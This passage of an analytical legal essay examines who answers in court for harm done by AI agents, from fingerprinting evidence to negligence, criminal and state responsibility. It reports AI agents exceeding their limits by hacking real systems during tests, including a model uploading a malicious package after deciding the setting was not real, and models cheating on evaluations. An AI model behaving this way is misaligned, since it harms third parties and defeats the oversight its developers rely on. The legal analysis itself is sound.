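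The presumptions cover whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. They don't clearly help a patient who can't show whose product it was. The fifth step might help if a court treated identifying the model as part of causation, but the directive seems to be written for cases where the product is already known. A fingerprint could be more useful at the first step, where the patient only has to show that the claim is plausible to get access to better evidence.

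The patient still has to choose a defendant first. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let people seek evidence about a suspected high-risk system before suing, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In the US, claimants can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and subpoena a provider's account records to identify the defendant, if they know which provider to ask.

### Should courts presume in the claimant's favour?

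The best argument for these presumptions is that the developer usually has the evidence. A victim can't inspect a model's training, its safeguards or the requests it received, and the logs may disappear after 30 days. If withholding evidence counts against the developer, the developer has a reason to keep good records and produce them. A developer that did nothing wrong can use the same records to clear itself, so the burden on a careful company should be fairly light.

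Presumptions can make the wrong company pay. A forger who imitates Claude's style could create a plausible claim against Anthropic, and the company might settle to avoid disclosing its records. Presumptions could also push developers to store more of customers' private conversations, or to delete them sooner if courts didn't treat lawful deletion as a failure to disclose.

Open-weight developers have a worse problem, because they have no logs they could use to show their model wasn't involved. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some of these developers but probably not all.

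The objections to a presumption are much stronger for the model's identity than for defect or causation. Once a claimant has independent evidence that a company's model was involved, it seems fair to make that company explain how its product worked. Presuming that the model was the company's is harder to justify, and makes sense mainly when the company had records that could settle the question and refused to produce them.

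### When the evidence leaves several models

Suppose investigators establish that one of three models, each from a different developer, caused a loss of $1 million. The probabilities are 45% for model A, 35% for B and 20% for C. Under the ordinary US civil standard of "more likely than not", the victim loses against all three developers, even though one of their models caused the loss.

American courts have two well-known exceptions. One, alternative liability, comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. If a court did the same with the three models, the victim could recover the full $1 million from any developer that couldn't prove its model didn't cause the harm.

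The rule depends on both hunters having been careless towards the victim, but two of the three developers may have done nothing except offer a model that writes or acts like the one that caused the harm. The true source should also be among the defendants (the closed-set assumption), so the case is no longer comparable to *Summers* if there is a substantial chance that an unlisted fine-tune was responsible. The burden of proof would also be hardest for open-weight developers to meet, because they have no logs to search.

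Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had made DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy, and the daughters could rarely find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, and each company paid in proportion to its own share. The companies had all used the same formula, so over many cases each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

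Unlike the DES sold by different manufacturers, AI models differ from one another in their abilities and safeguards. A developer with 70% of ordinary sales might account for very few attacks if criminals prefer a model that never refuses. In a case about a single intrusion, a court also can't rely on errors evening out over many similar cases. American courts have often refused to extend market-share liability to products that vary in risk, including guns and lead paint.

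A court could instead divide the loss by probability, so that A's developer paid $450,000, B's $350,000 and C's $200,000. This would be fairer than dividing it by sales if the probabilities were accurate, but it would make two innocent companies pay, and fingerprint scores are rarely calibrated well enough to set the amounts. If all the remaining candidates belong to one developer, as with two OpenAI models, the court doesn't need to divide the loss, because the victim knows which company to sue without knowing which model was responsible.

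### Getting the evidence into a US court

The simplest evidence is an admission. The Federal Rules of Evidence let a party use its opponent's own statements, so a claimant suing OpenAI could offer the company's announcement that its models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion and wouldn't need a model fingerprinting expert.

A log is also fairly easy to admit as evidence. Rule 901 requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party offering it claims it is. For a machine record, a witness can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can certify this in writing and can authenticate a copied file by its hash. Federal courts have also held that a statement generated entirely by a machine isn't hearsay, because no person made it.

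A log that passes this test may still be false, and the other side can argue that it is incomplete or that someone altered it.

A watermark result or a fingerprint usually needs an expert, because jurors can't interpret a z-score or a similarity score by themselves. Under Rule 702, as amended in 2023, the party calling the expert has to show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
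- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges often use the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* summarises these as testability, peer review and publication, the known or potential error rate, and general acceptance among the relevant scientists. Afroze argues that courts apply the error-rate factor inconsistently to forensic software. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeals court admitted results from the DNA program STRmix without requiring separate error rates for different kinds of sample.

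Suppose police seize the machine that attacked the hospital. The harness still works, but it sends its requests to a reseller that doesn't identify the model. An expert fingerprints the agent by giving it the programming tasks that Wang and colleagues used, and concludes that it runs on Claude.

The method is testable and published, and it has a measured error rate. At its strict setting (59% correct identifications, 2.5% wrong matches), a match to Claude would be about 24 times more probable if the agent were Claude than if it were an unknown model like those in the test, even if every wrong match had named Claude. But the test included only four unknown models, and nobody has shown what happens when an operator tries to disguise the agent. The method is also too new to be generally accepted.

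The last part of Rule 702 is probably the hardest to satisfy. The method needs reference data for each harness, so the published accuracy may not apply if the attacker's harness is different or modified. The reseller or operator may also have switched models since the attack. Afroze describes a similar problem in other forensic software, where the version that researchers validated may not be the one that produced the evidence.

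A judge should probably exclude the expert's claim that Claude carried out the attack. The judge is more likely to admit the narrower opinion that the seized agent now behaves more like Claude than like the other models tested, provided the expert first validates the method on the agent's harness. Police could use the test result to decide which developer's records to seek.

The parties may also dispute access to the method. Afroze notes that courts in California and Pennsylvania declined to make developers of DNA software hand over their source code, while in *State v. Pickett* (2021) a New Jersey court ordered disclosure to the defence under a protective order. A defendant accused on the strength of a watermark could ask for the key and the raw scores on similar terms. In a criminal trial, the defence can also usually insist on cross-examining the analyst. Not all state courts follow *Daubert*,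 and New York's emphasis on general acceptance would make a new agent fingerprint especially hard to introduce as evidence.

Proposed Rule 707 covers machine output, such as a printout reading "Claude: 95%", that a party offers without an expert. It would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to that output if they would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, under the rulemaking timetable, cannot take effect before December 2027. For now, a party may try to have the printout admitted as an ordinary machine record under Rule 901, although a judge can still treat it as expert opinion.

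### Who would answer for Anthropic's incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had already admitted that the models were its own, but that leaves most of the case undecided because the dispute is about the company's conduct. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

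Anthropic's three incidents are more complicated because several organisations were involved. Anthropic developed the models, and Irregular, an outside evaluation company, provided the test environment. A misconfiguration left machines connected to the internet. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the prompts described a simulation without internet access but set no limit on where the models could look. It also reports Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about the connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The operator was whoever wrote the prompts and started the runs, which could have been Anthropic, Irregular or both.

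A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. The argument would be different for each role:

- **Developer.** The victim could argue that Anthropic should have checked the isolation itself before testing models that could hack. Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its public models, which were off for these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. This helps the victim show that leaving them off made a difference, but a test of maximum ability needs some safeguards off, so it doesn't show that the decision was careless.
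- **Evaluator.** The misconfiguration is the obvious failure, but the victim would need to know who set up the connection, what checks were normal and what Anthropic had asked for. A contract between the two companies may decide which of them finally pays, but it doesn't settle what either owes a stranger.
- **Operator.** The victim would have to show that a careful operator would have listed the permitted targets and watched the runs. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's domain, which somebody could have checked beforehand.

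Anthropic might also argue that Irregular was an independent contractor. American law generally doesn't make a client pay for harm caused by a contractor's carelessness, but it has exceptions for unusually dangerous work. A victim would argue that testing hacking agents qualifies.

Foreseeability depends partly on timing. The earliest incident happened in April, before anyone had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. But developers already had some warning that models break the rules of tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's earlier finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A company that ran the same test in the same way in December would have a much weaker defence.

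Causation is least clear for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran the package themselves, without the model breaking into them. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to test them for malware. A defendant could argue that the security company accepted the risk of running unknown code. But an intervening act usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, and it is foreseeable that people will download packages from a public registry.

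In the transcript, the model considered whether this might be a real attack, then reasoned that it wasn't. A model isn't a legal person, so the victim can't simply treat its reasoning as Anthropic's knowledge. The transcript is still useful evidence of what a person or program monitoring the run could have noticed in time to stop it.

If a court found several parties at fault, it would have to divide the loss. Suppose a victim lost $1 million and a jury put 50% of the fault on the developer, 40% on the evaluator and 10% on the victim. In states with joint liability, the victim could collect the full $900,000 from either company, and the two companies would then divide it between themselves. In other states, the victim would collect $500,000 from the developer and $400,000 from the evaluator. Many US courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat a claim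 for the cost of an investigation even if the attribution were well supported.

### Criminal conviction

Prosecutors must prove both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that most ordinary offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The main US computer crime law generally requires intentional access without authorisation. An operator who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network fits that description well, whichever model the agent runs on.

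The difficulty is proving who the operator was. In the hospital example, the classifier and watermark together made it 99.9% likely that Claude wrote the note, if nothing had misled both tests. That might satisfy a jury that Claude wrote it, but it is not evidence of who gave the instructions. Account records may identify the account holder, but the defence can reply that somebody stole the account. Prosecutors would want the instructions themselves and evidence linking them to the defendant, such as a seized device or a payment.

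Developers are much harder to convict when a customer commits the crime. Aiding a crime requires intending it to succeed, which Just Security illustrates with two prosecutions. Managers of the classified-ads site Backpage edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting around the site's rules, and several were convicted. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. A developer that sells general access to a model is more like FedEx, while one that tuned a model for criminals and advertised it to them would be more like Backpage.

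When a developer's own test goes wrong, prosecutors would probably have to rely on an offence that requires only recklessness, meaning that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Juries have been reluctant to find recklessness in cases about products. Indiana prosecuted Ford over a fatal fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous, and the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver and not the company. A developer's internal warnings could therefore matter more at trial than any evidence about which of its models acted.

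### Responsibility of a state

International law has no single standard of proof, so it doesn't fit neatly at the top of this ladder. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something as grave as genocide. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), it allowed more use of inference because the accused state had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence was. Most accusations of hacking never reach a court. A government that retaliates relies on its own assessment, and may itself break international law if it targets the wrong state.

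A state's legal responsibility for an incident depends on its relationship to the people who carried it out. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation, so money and general support were not enough.

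If an army officer runs an agent that goes further than the officer intended, the state would probably still be responsible, because one of its organs is using the agent as equipment. Responsibility is less clear if a private contractor runs the agent and it attacks a target the state never chose. The state could argue that it controlled the contractor's operation but not this attack, and the contractor's instructions to the agent would be important evidence for both sides.

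A model's country of origin is almost no evidence that the country's government is responsible for an attack that used the model, whether it was DeepSeek's model from China or Claude from the United States. To hold China responsible for the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, another government would need evidence that the people behind the accounts belonged to a Chinese state body or took instructions from one.
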